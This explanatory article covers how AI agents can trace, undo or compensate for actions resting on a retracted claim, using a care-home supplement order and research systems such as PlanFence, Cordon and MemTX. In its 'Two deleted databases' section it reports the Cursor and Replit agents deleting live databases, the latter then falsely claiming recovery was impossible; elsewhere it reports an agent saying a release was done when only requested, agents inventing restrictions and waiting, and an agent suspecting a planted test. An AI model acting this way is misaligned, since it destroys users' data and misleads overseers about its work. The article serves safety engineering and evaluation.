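Database researchers developed a method for undoing a series of steps while looking for a better way to run long jobs. A database normally runs a job as a single transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all, but a long transaction ties up data that shorter ones need. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting the long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other jobs run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole saga finishes or *compensating transactions* make up for the steps that were completed. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, point out that individual steps can become permanent before the saga as a whole does, so the database can't simply discard them.

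The compensating actions run in reverse order. arc42's *Saga Pattern* notes that the result is never a true rollback, because audit records remain and other people may have seen the intermediate states. Some sagas contain a point of no return, which Microsoft calls the *pivot*. After the pivot, a saga can reach a consistent result only by finishing the remaining steps. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction* advises placing irreversible steps after all critical checks have succeeded.

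Here is the March purchase as a saga:

| Step in March | Compensating action | Position in September |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set aside 2,400 dollars | Release the money | Possible only for money that comes back |
| 2. Order and receive 200 packs | Return the packs | Possible only for sealed packs |
| 3. Pay the supplier | Get a refund | Possible, minus a fee |
| 4. Tell carers to start the supplement | Tell carers to open no more packs | Possible |

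Working from the bottom up, the assistant first asks the carers to stop opening packs. If it arranged the return first, the supplier might come for 120 sealed packs and find only 110. The next two steps are harder to reverse, because the supplier will want the packs back before it pays a refund. The assistant should release the money last, so that nobody spends a refund that hasn't arrived.

Sagas were designed for a sequence that fails partway, usually soon after it starts. In the care home, every step succeeded, but the claim that justified them was withdrawn six months later. By then, some of the compensating actions may no longer be possible or worthwhile, so the assistant can't just run them all.

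### Returning the packs, or leaving them

Suppose residents have used or opened 80 packs, and 120 are still sealed. The supplier accepts sealed packs until September 30, refunds the March price minus a 20 percent restocking fee, and charges 90 dollars for collection. The company would get back:

120 × 12 − 20% of 1,440 − 90 = 1,440 − 288 − 90 = 1,062 dollars

If C1 turns out to hold after all, the homes will want those packs, and replacing them at 13 dollars each would cost 1,560 dollars. If C1 fails, the leftover packs are worth nothing to the company. The chance that C1 holds is one half, as before:

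| Choice | Value if C1 holds | Value if C1 fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the packs now | $1,062 | $1,062 | $1,062 |
| Keep them | $1,560 | $0 | $780 |
| Read the four trials, then decide | $1,560 | $1,062 | $1,311 |

Waiting is best if the answer arrives before the deadline. The assistant promised the managers a result by September 24, which leaves six days to arrange a collection. If the trials do not settle the question, the assistant will face the first two choices again on the 24th. If the deadline were September 15, the assistant would have to choose between them now, and returning the packs would be better unless C1 had more than a 68 percent chance of holding.

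With fewer sealed packs, it can be better to do nothing. Returning 20 packs would bring in 102 dollars, while keeping them would be worth 130 dollars on average. At these prices, returning the packs is better only if there are at least 30.

The packs may also be in use for another purpose. Suppose that in June a dietitian started giving the supplement to residents who eat too little. There is now a reason to keep that part of the stock that doesn't depend on T, so sending it back because of T would be over-invalidation. The assistant's March record can't show this new use, so the assistant has to ask.

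### Checking the inputs just before acting

The journal published the retraction in September, so no check in March could have found it. Checks could still stop a later order that depends on T. Suppose the Elm House manager prepared Monday's reorder in August and left it for the assistant to send.

Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, describe how such an order can go wrong even when the agent's memory is up to date. One agent plans a shipment, a customer cancels, and another agent retrieves both the latest plan and the latest requirement. The second agent then follows the plan, even though it is based on the old requirement.

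The PlanFence system stores links from each plan to the exact input versions it used. Just before a protected action, it follows those links and compares three versions of each input: the one the plan used, the one the agent holds, and the one the input's owner now has. If they differ, the agent may replan once. A second mismatch, or missing evidence, blocks the action.

In one test, S-Bus, another system that checks whether an agent's inputs have changed, needed the links to detect conflicts. S-Bus normally tracks only what the current session has read. After one agent handed a plan to another, it detected none of 30 conflicts, but it detected all 30 when the researchers supplied the input versions the plan was based on. In 30 live workflows run by five agents, a requirement changed after planning. Agents with PlanFence completed all 30 correctly. Agents that only refreshed their memory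 acted on the old plan every time, but this was almost certain to happen because they refreshed it after choosing the action.

The check delayed each action by 143 to 237 milliseconds over a 64-fold range of update rates. Announcing every change to every agent took 52 milliseconds at the lowest rate and 1,196 at the highest, so announcements are faster when changes are rare. PlanFence can also get stuck. When there were two relevant changes a second and replanning took two seconds, it blocked all 30 trials. An input can also still change in the short gap between the check and the action.

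PlanFence would work for Monday's reorder only if the application listed T as an input and treated T's retraction as a new version. A check that looks only for changes since the agent last read its inputs is weaker. In Chu's experiments, such a check never blocked anything, and it let superseded values through in a control condition that kept outdated items in memory.

### Holding back steps that can't be undone

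*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system of the same name that delays the effects of a whole task until it can check them together. The system makes local changes in a separate copy, called shadow state, and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It also records which later steps used which results. At the end of the task, it checks all of this against the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. Then it either saves the changes and sends the contents of the outbox, or discards both.

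Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows, such as a password copied from a log into a summary and then into a chat message. On 45 risky workflows, agents without protection caused a harmful effect every time. Defenses adapted from existing tools stopped 14 of them in advance, and Cordon stopped all 45. Its median rollback time was 4.17 milliseconds, which covers only local changes. Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can help with an audit or a compensating action but can't recall the message.

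MemTX, the protocol described earlier, puts the barrier in memory instead. A new belief starts as a draft. Before accepting it, the protocol checks the evidence, the dates, whether it conflicts with other beliefs, and whether anything it depends on is being revoked. While any draft remains unchecked, the agent can't issue refunds, send outside emails or take other irreversible actions.

Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 90 cases, of which 60 contained a trap and 30 were legitimate tasks that the agent should complete. With four of the five models, MemTX succeeded in 81 to 96 percent of cases, compared with 68 to 83 percent for the best alternative. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, it scored 75.6 percent and a version of Cordon with added revocation scored 77.8, a statistical tie. But MemTX finished all 24 refund episodes with GPT-5.5 without a wrong refund, while the modified Cordon succeeded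 in half and caused harm in a quarter. On 56 harder cases that combined several problems, MemTX scored 88 to 93 percent with four models but only 52 percent with the weakest.

However, the gate fails when an agent copies something into a summary without recording where it came from. MemTX then has no edge to check, and every model failed every case of this kind. The main tests also used only the weaker form of the gate. The stricter form requires memory to contain at least one belief approved for action, but that belief can be unrelated to the action. MemTX also fixes in advance whether a tool's effects are reversible, so it can't represent a refund that can be stopped today but not tomorrow.

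The similarly named *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) protects only the memory itself. It accepts a new value if all its words appear in the cited passage in the same order. In a test built from 12 conversations, it accepted all 60 supported values and rejected all 179 altered ones, which had added negations, swapped words or changed word order. But the rule as stated would also accept "safe for residents" if the passage said "not safe for residents", an error the test's alterations didn't cover.

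MemTxn also saves a snapshot of which version of each fact is current. After simulated faults that damaged several entries, it restored the whole set, while undoing a single entry left a mixture of old and new. A snapshot is useful immediately after a bad write, but restoring a March snapshot in September would also bring back every other outdated fact from March. For C1, the assistant therefore needs the selective repair described earlier. Restoring memory also doesn't return any packs.

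### Storing an undo plan with each action

The survey *Always-On Agents* calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and observes that an agent can't roll back actions if it never recorded how to undo them. *SagaLLM* (2025) stores each step's inputs, outputs, reasoning and context so that another agent can compensate for that step later. According to *POLAR* (2026), the STRATUS system keeps a stack of executed actions for an undo agent to reverse.

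For the March order, the undo plan might read:

- **Action:** supplier order for 200 packs, resting on C1 and C2
- **To cancel:** phone the supplier before dispatch on March 4
- **To compensate:** return sealed packs by September 30, less 20 percent and 90 dollars for collection
- **Check first:** number of sealed packs, and whether anyone now needs them for another purpose
- **Who decides:** head of purchasing, or the deputy if there is no answer within two days
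- **If nobody decides:** keep the packs

The return deadline should go in a calendar as well as in the plan. In August, a calendar reminder could have prompted the assistant to check T's status while a return was still possible. The plan should also give the return its own reference number, so that if the supplier's website times out and the assistant resubmits the request, the supplier can recognize the duplicate and won't send two vans.

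### Two deleted databases

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when its credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which took about nine seconds. The agent's belief that the deletion would affect only the test environment had never had any support, so the error did not come from a changed source. When the founder, Jeremy Crane, confronted it, the agent said that it had guessed and "didn't verify."

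Railway, which hosted the database, initially indicated that it could recover neither the database nor its backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). But after Crane reached Railway's chief executive, the company restored the data within 30 minutes. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent had used an API that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

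In a similar case in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback wouldn't work (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin recovered the data himself. In a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, he wrote that the agent had claimed it had destroyed every version of the database.

Both agents' vivid confessions are poor evidence of why they acted, because models readily admit to errors. Replit's agent also wrongly told its user that nobody could undo its action. Such a statement is another claim to check, preferably with whoever runs the system. Both recoveries relied on copies that the agent happened not to have destroyed, so neither company should count on being able to recover its data next time.

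### Who authorizes a rollback

Permission to place an order does not necessarily include permission to reverse it. An undo is a new action, based on new evidence, and its effects may be harder to reverse than the original's. If the assistant returns the packs and C1 then turns out to be true, the company will have received 1,062 dollars for stock that costs 1,560 dollars to replace.

The assistant should therefore classify the undo separately from the action it reverses. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that if an action is reversible, the agent should act and then notify someone. If it is compensable, the agent should ask or stay within an agreed budget, and if recovery is difficult, it should ask every time. They would never let an agent take an irreversible action on its own authority. Under these rules, the assistant could put Monday's reorder on hold and tell the manager afterwards, because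 she can release it with one click. Returning the packs would need her approval or a budget that covers the 378 dollars in fees.

An agent has good reason to undo an action automatically when delay does damage and a mistaken undo is easy to fix. An outage gets worse while the agent waits for approval, and people who receive too many requests may approve them without reading them. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks, one version of their policy would have paused for approval 1,904 times. Only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a pause.

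Asking before undoing an action is better when the evidence might be wrong or other people may have built on the action. In one PlanFence experiment, the researchers gave the acting agent the current requirement before it chose an action, and it chose correctly in 28 of 30 tasks. It completed none of them, because a second agent auditing the result still had the old requirement and reversed the correct action. An assistant that acted on a forged retraction notice would make the same mistake, so it needs to authenticate the notice first.

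Asking before returning the packs is also fairly cheap. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone needs them for another purpose, returning them without asking would risk a 498-dollar loss, or about 50 dollars on average. Asking takes a few minutes of a manager's time, which costs 15 dollars. The deadline is weeks away, so there is time to wait for the answer.

The assistant should ask whoever is responsible for what would change, who may not be the person who approved the original action. The head of purchasing can approve the refund, but only the dietitian can say whether residents need the packs. Authority may have changed since March, so the assistant should check who holds it now. If the head of purchasing and the dietitian disagree, the packs should stay where they are until someone senior to both decides, because returning them is harder to undo than keeping them.

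The assistant should record whatever they decide like any other action, with its own undo plan and a dependency edge to the retraction notice. If the journal later reinstates T, the trace will then include the return, and the company can decide whether to buy the packs again.

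## Testing the whole procedure

Before the next retraction, the company should test whether its assistant corrects itself. Counting complaints won't show this, because users may not check what the assistant told them. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents debate on their users' behalf. Only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion that their agent had submitted, which could mean that the agents were accurate or that few users checked.

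A single overall score isn't enough either, because two memories with similar scores can need different fixes. In the MemShift experiments, Xu and colleagues compared two memories after a definition changed. One never detected a change and got 7.5 percent of the affected values right. The other detected nearly every change but recalculated badly, and got 6.7 percent right.

### A measure for each stage

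| Stage | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Share of source changes that the agent recorded, with the right kind of change |
| Finding | Share of the items affected by a noticed change that the agent flagged |
| Wrong withdrawals | Share of still-valid items that the agent took out of use |
| Repairing | Share of flagged items that ended up right, whether re-derived or properly withdrawn |
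| Reaching | Share of people who received a claim, since repaired, who now know about the change |
| Resolving actions | Share of actions based on a failed claim that someone reversed, offset or decided to leave |
| Time | Days from the change in the source until the last recipient knew |

Repairing memory does not improve the "reaching" measure. *Honest but Wrong* (2026) formally defines an "erroneous truth not retracted" as an honest statement that the speaker now disbelieves but lets the listener go on believing. Under this definition, the speaker can retract the statement only by telling that same listener. The company would need a slightly wider definition, because the assistant lacks support for C1 but doesn't disbelieve it.

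To check the assistant's actions, the company should look at the supplier's account instead of the assistant's report. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested agents on simulated banking work. One agent told a customer that the bank's claim on a truck "has been released" when it had only requested the release.

The time measure has to include errors that nobody has corrected yet. Otherwise, an agent that ignores every difficult case will look fast. Delay matters because claims go out of date quickly. *EverydayBench* (2026) compares agents' answers with the live web pages they cite. The average score for one fixed set of answers fell from 69.0 to 61.4 percent in 30 days.

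### How the stages multiply

Suppose the assistant has made 1,000 claims whose sources later fail, and has sent each to one person. It notices 90 percent of the changes, finds 80 percent of the affected claims, repairs 90 percent of those and reaches 70 percent of the recipients. That leaves 900 claims after the first stage, then 720, 648 and about 454. Although each stage succeeds at least 70 percent of the time, only about 45 percent of the errors are corrected for the people who relied on them.

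| Stage improved | Current rate | Total if the rate rises 10 points | Total if the stage is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 90% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Finding | 80% | 51.0% | 56.7% |
| Repairing | 90% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Reaching | 70% | 51.8% | 64.8% |

A ten-point improvement helps most at the weakest stage, though the differences are small. The last column matters more. Even if the assistant noticed, found and repaired everything, 30 percent of the recipients would still believe the old claim. Keeping a list of recipients is also easier than making a model reason better, so the company should probably start with the list.

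The test should count wrong withdrawals separately. Suppose the assistant also has 10,000 sound claims, each sent to one person, and wrongly withdraws 2 percent of them, or 200. If it reaches 70 percent of those recipients too, it sends 140 false corrections alongside 454 real ones, so nearly one correction in four is false.

Different agents fail most often at different stages. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed six systems through 60 simulated days of household and work problems. Grok made a timely, well-founded judgment about 50.2 percent of the problems but took an effective action on only 28.0 percent. Gemini opened a relevant source for 87.5 percent but identified the specific problem in only 56.2 percent. Grok would benefit most from acting effectively on more of its judgments, while Gemini first needs to recognize more problems.

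### When failures come together

Multiplying the four rates gives the exact share of errors corrected only if the company measures each rate among the items that passed the earlier stages. If it tests every stage separately on all items, the same rates could mean that the share corrected is anything from 30 percent, if no claim fails more than one stage, to 70 percent, if all the failures fall on the same claims.

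The failures probably overlap somewhat. If the assistant kept no record of its March email, it can neither trace the email to T nor look up who received it. Keeping that record would address both failures, so better record-keeping may help more than the table shows.

*ClawMark* (2026) shows this kind of clustering in 100 simulated office tasks, each lasting several working days. The best weighted score was 75.8 percent, but no system fully completed more than 20 percent of the tasks. If each check had an independent 75.8 percent chance of passing, a typical task, with 15 checks, would be fully completed less than 2 percent of the time, and the shortest, with six checks, would be completed only 19 percent of the time. So the failures must have been concentrated in some of the tasks.

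Shared failures also make a second agent less useful as a reviewer. Shen and colleagues gave several agents the same memory store. When one agent acted on a revoked policy, another did the same in 96.3 percent of cases, and still did so in 81.7 percent when the first agent didn't save its decision. A reviewer should read the current sources for itself.

### A retraction drill

The most direct test is to give the assistant sources, let it rely on them, and then change them:

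1. Copy the company's systems into a test environment with test accounts for managers and suppliers. False medical evidence in the live system could hurt a resident.
2. Plant trial reports, price lists and policies, and give the assistant ordinary tasks that need them.
3. Record which claims, messages and orders used each source.
4. Several sessions later, change some of the sources. Retract some with a notice, edit others silently, and replace others because the simulated world has changed.
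5. Leave the assistant alone, and inspect its memory, sent messages and orders after a day, a week and a month.
6. Ask for ordinary help that depends on the changed facts, such as a reorder for Elm House.

The test's last request shouldn't hint that anything has changed. *BlindToChange* (2026) uses both direct questions about an update and indirect ones where the agent has to think to look for one.

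The drill also needs claims that resemble the affected ones but should survive. These could include a claim based on a second supplement trial that nobody retracts, a claim that loses one source but still has an independent one, and a March price that was right in March. An assistant that withdraws everything would score perfectly on the changed sources but fail on these. The company can also run the same drill without the source changes to see what the assistant would have withdrawn anyway. *SWE-Shift* (2026) uses matched runs like these for coding agents, in 120 scenarios where the agent must adapt to a change and keep the work that is still valid.

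The planted material has to look ordinary, because an agent that suspects a test may check its sources more carefully than usual. In a development run of *Bank-World*, an agent described an email as "likely planted" and raised the possibility that the task was a trap.

A procedure that passes every trial may still miss some cases. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 with n = 60 gives p = 0.049, so after 60 trials without a miss, the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is about 5 percent. One miss in the 60 trials raises the bound to nearly 8 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 299 trials without a miss. The look-alikes may need 299 trials, because the assistant has far more sound claims than failed ones.

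The trials also have to be independent. If the 60 claims come from six sources, and all the claims from one source pass or fail together, the company has only six independent trials, and the upper bound is 39 percent. Running the same 20 cases three times doesn't give 60 independent trials either. In *OptionWorld*, 64.8 percent of failures came from problems that the same system failed in all three runs. The company should also repeat the drill after it changes the model or the memory system, since the old result may no longer apply.

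### StateMemBench

Published benchmarks test parts of this procedure. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced StateMemBench, a set of 322 questions about 234 simulated conversations. Every change and every link between facts appears explicitly in the conversations, so the system doesn't have to guess that one fact affects another. A program computes the right answer and the answer a careless reader would give, such as a total that nobody recalculated. Some questions, called anti-traps, check that the system keeps a value that is still correct.

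These are the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| System | Right answer | Careless reader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 14.9% | 64.0% |
| Mem0 | 17.7% | 59.9% |
| LightMem | 1.2% | 14.9% |
| StateMem | 36.3% | 49.1% |

LightMem gave the fewest careless answers only because most of its answers matched none of the plausible options. A drill should therefore count right answers as well as outdated ones.

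Fan and colleagues' own system, StateMem, marks replaced facts and flags whatever depends on them for rechecking. Marking helped most. The system scored slightly higher, at 37.3 percent, without the flagging, which had also led it to discard valid values in long conversations. Fan and colleagues regard StateMem's lead on this benchmark as an upper bound because its design addresses the same mistakes that the questions target.

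### RECON

*RECON* (Arya, 2026) tests something closer to the retraction of T. The benchmark has 1,604 questions about 24 invented criminal, medical and financial case files. In its cascade questions, the file includes a report that a piece of evidence has failed, for example because a sample was contaminated, and the system has to say which conclusions no longer hold and which are still supported by independent evidence.

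Across all question types, the best system answered 22.4 percent correctly. A model given the underlying facts and links as structured data instead of the written file answered 54.6 percent correctly. On the cascade questions, which give partial credit, the memory product Supermemory scored 0.708. The best model reading the whole file scored 0.361, and the score with structured data was 0.939. These results are further evidence for recording dependencies before anyone needs them.

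Even when systems that searched the file had retrieved every relevant passage, they got only 20.6 percent of questions right. When they hadn't, they got 1.3 percent right. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do much better. The answer key is also open to dispute, since the majority of human checkers agreed with it on 86.3 percent of a sample of 200 questions.

### What the benchmarks leave out

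*VibeLifeBench* (2026) comes closest to testing the whole procedure. It has 200 everyday tasks with a median length of 29 simulated days, and 1,483 unannounced changes. Its checks cover bookings, files, replies and sent email. The seven models tested passed 18.5 to 32.0 percent of the checks on carrying changes through to later work, although the researchers sorted checks into this group by keyword.

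| Benchmark | How changes arrive | Tests items that should survive | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| STALE | Implied in conversation | No | Answers |
| StateMemBench | Stated in conversation | Yes | Answers |
| RECON | Stated in a case file | Yes | Answers |
| FALLOUT | Notices or failed checks | Yes | Next action |
| StateChangeBench | New observation | Yes | State of memory |
| PACMI | New evidence | No, none linked to the change | Answers |
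| MemShift | Changed records or definitions | Yes | Answers |
| ClawMark | Announced or silent | No separate score | Files, email and other records |
| VibeLifeBench | Announced or silent | No separate score | Bookings, files, email and replies |

None of the nine separately scores correcting a message that someone has already received. The email checks in *ClawMark* and *VibeLifeBench* could cover this in individual tasks, but the total scores don't show whether they do. Rupawalla lists a similar test as future work, in which an agent discovers that an earlier payment was wrong and corrects the accounts, the records and what the bank told the customer. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that the papers it covers on how bad information spreads between agents don't yet show how to list everything affected, undo finished work or notify users.

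The benchmarks are also limited because they all use invented or simulated cases, and StateChangeBench and PACMI are small. Language models grade the answers in STALE and StateMemBench and the free-form answers in RECON, and a model can grade consistently and still be wrong. FALLOUT and StateChangeBench share a first author, Yiqi Wang, and PACMI comes from an overlapping team, so agreement among these three is weaker evidence than agreement among benchmarks from separate teams.

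### Symptoms and likely causes

When a drill fails, the kind of wrong result often suggests the cause. In *DeliverBench* (2026), an agent wrote a note with a corrected payment but left the old amount in the schedule used for later calculations. *PAST-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that had saved a note that a deadline had moved to June 16 but, when it needed the date, reported that none was recorded.

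Summaries can still contain a retracted claim after the original fact is deleted. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) tested this with a real retraction. Deleting the facts taken directly from the retracted paper reduced the share of contaminated searches only from 32.2 to 28.0 percent, because the conclusions and summaries drawn from those facts remained.

An agent may also notice a problem and then wait for no good reason. In *OptionWorld*, restrictions that agents invented for themselves were the main problem in 18.9 percent of the classified failures. One agent saved a rejected request as an instruction to wait for another record, and was still waiting days later.

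| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats the old claim | It missed the change, or its search returns withdrawn items | Whether memory contains the notice |
| It knows the new fact but plans around the old one | It accepts outdated premises in requests | The same request without the premise |
| The note is right but the budget is old | The update stopped too early | Dependency edges from the old price |
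| Summaries still contain the claim | Nobody recorded what they rest on | Provenance of each summary |
| Sound claims disappear | Edges are too broad, or the agent ignores independent support | The look-alikes with a second source |
| The new answer is wrong too | Re-derivation failed | Whether a program could do the calculation |
| The agent can't find a correction it saved | Its search misses the note | A search using the words of the request |
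| New askers get the right answer, but earlier recipients don't | The agent repaired memory and told nobody | The recipient list and sent messages |
| The agent notices, then waits | It saved a restriction that nobody imposed | Where the restriction came from |
| The agent reports a return that the supplier never received | It treats a request as a finished action | The supplier's records |
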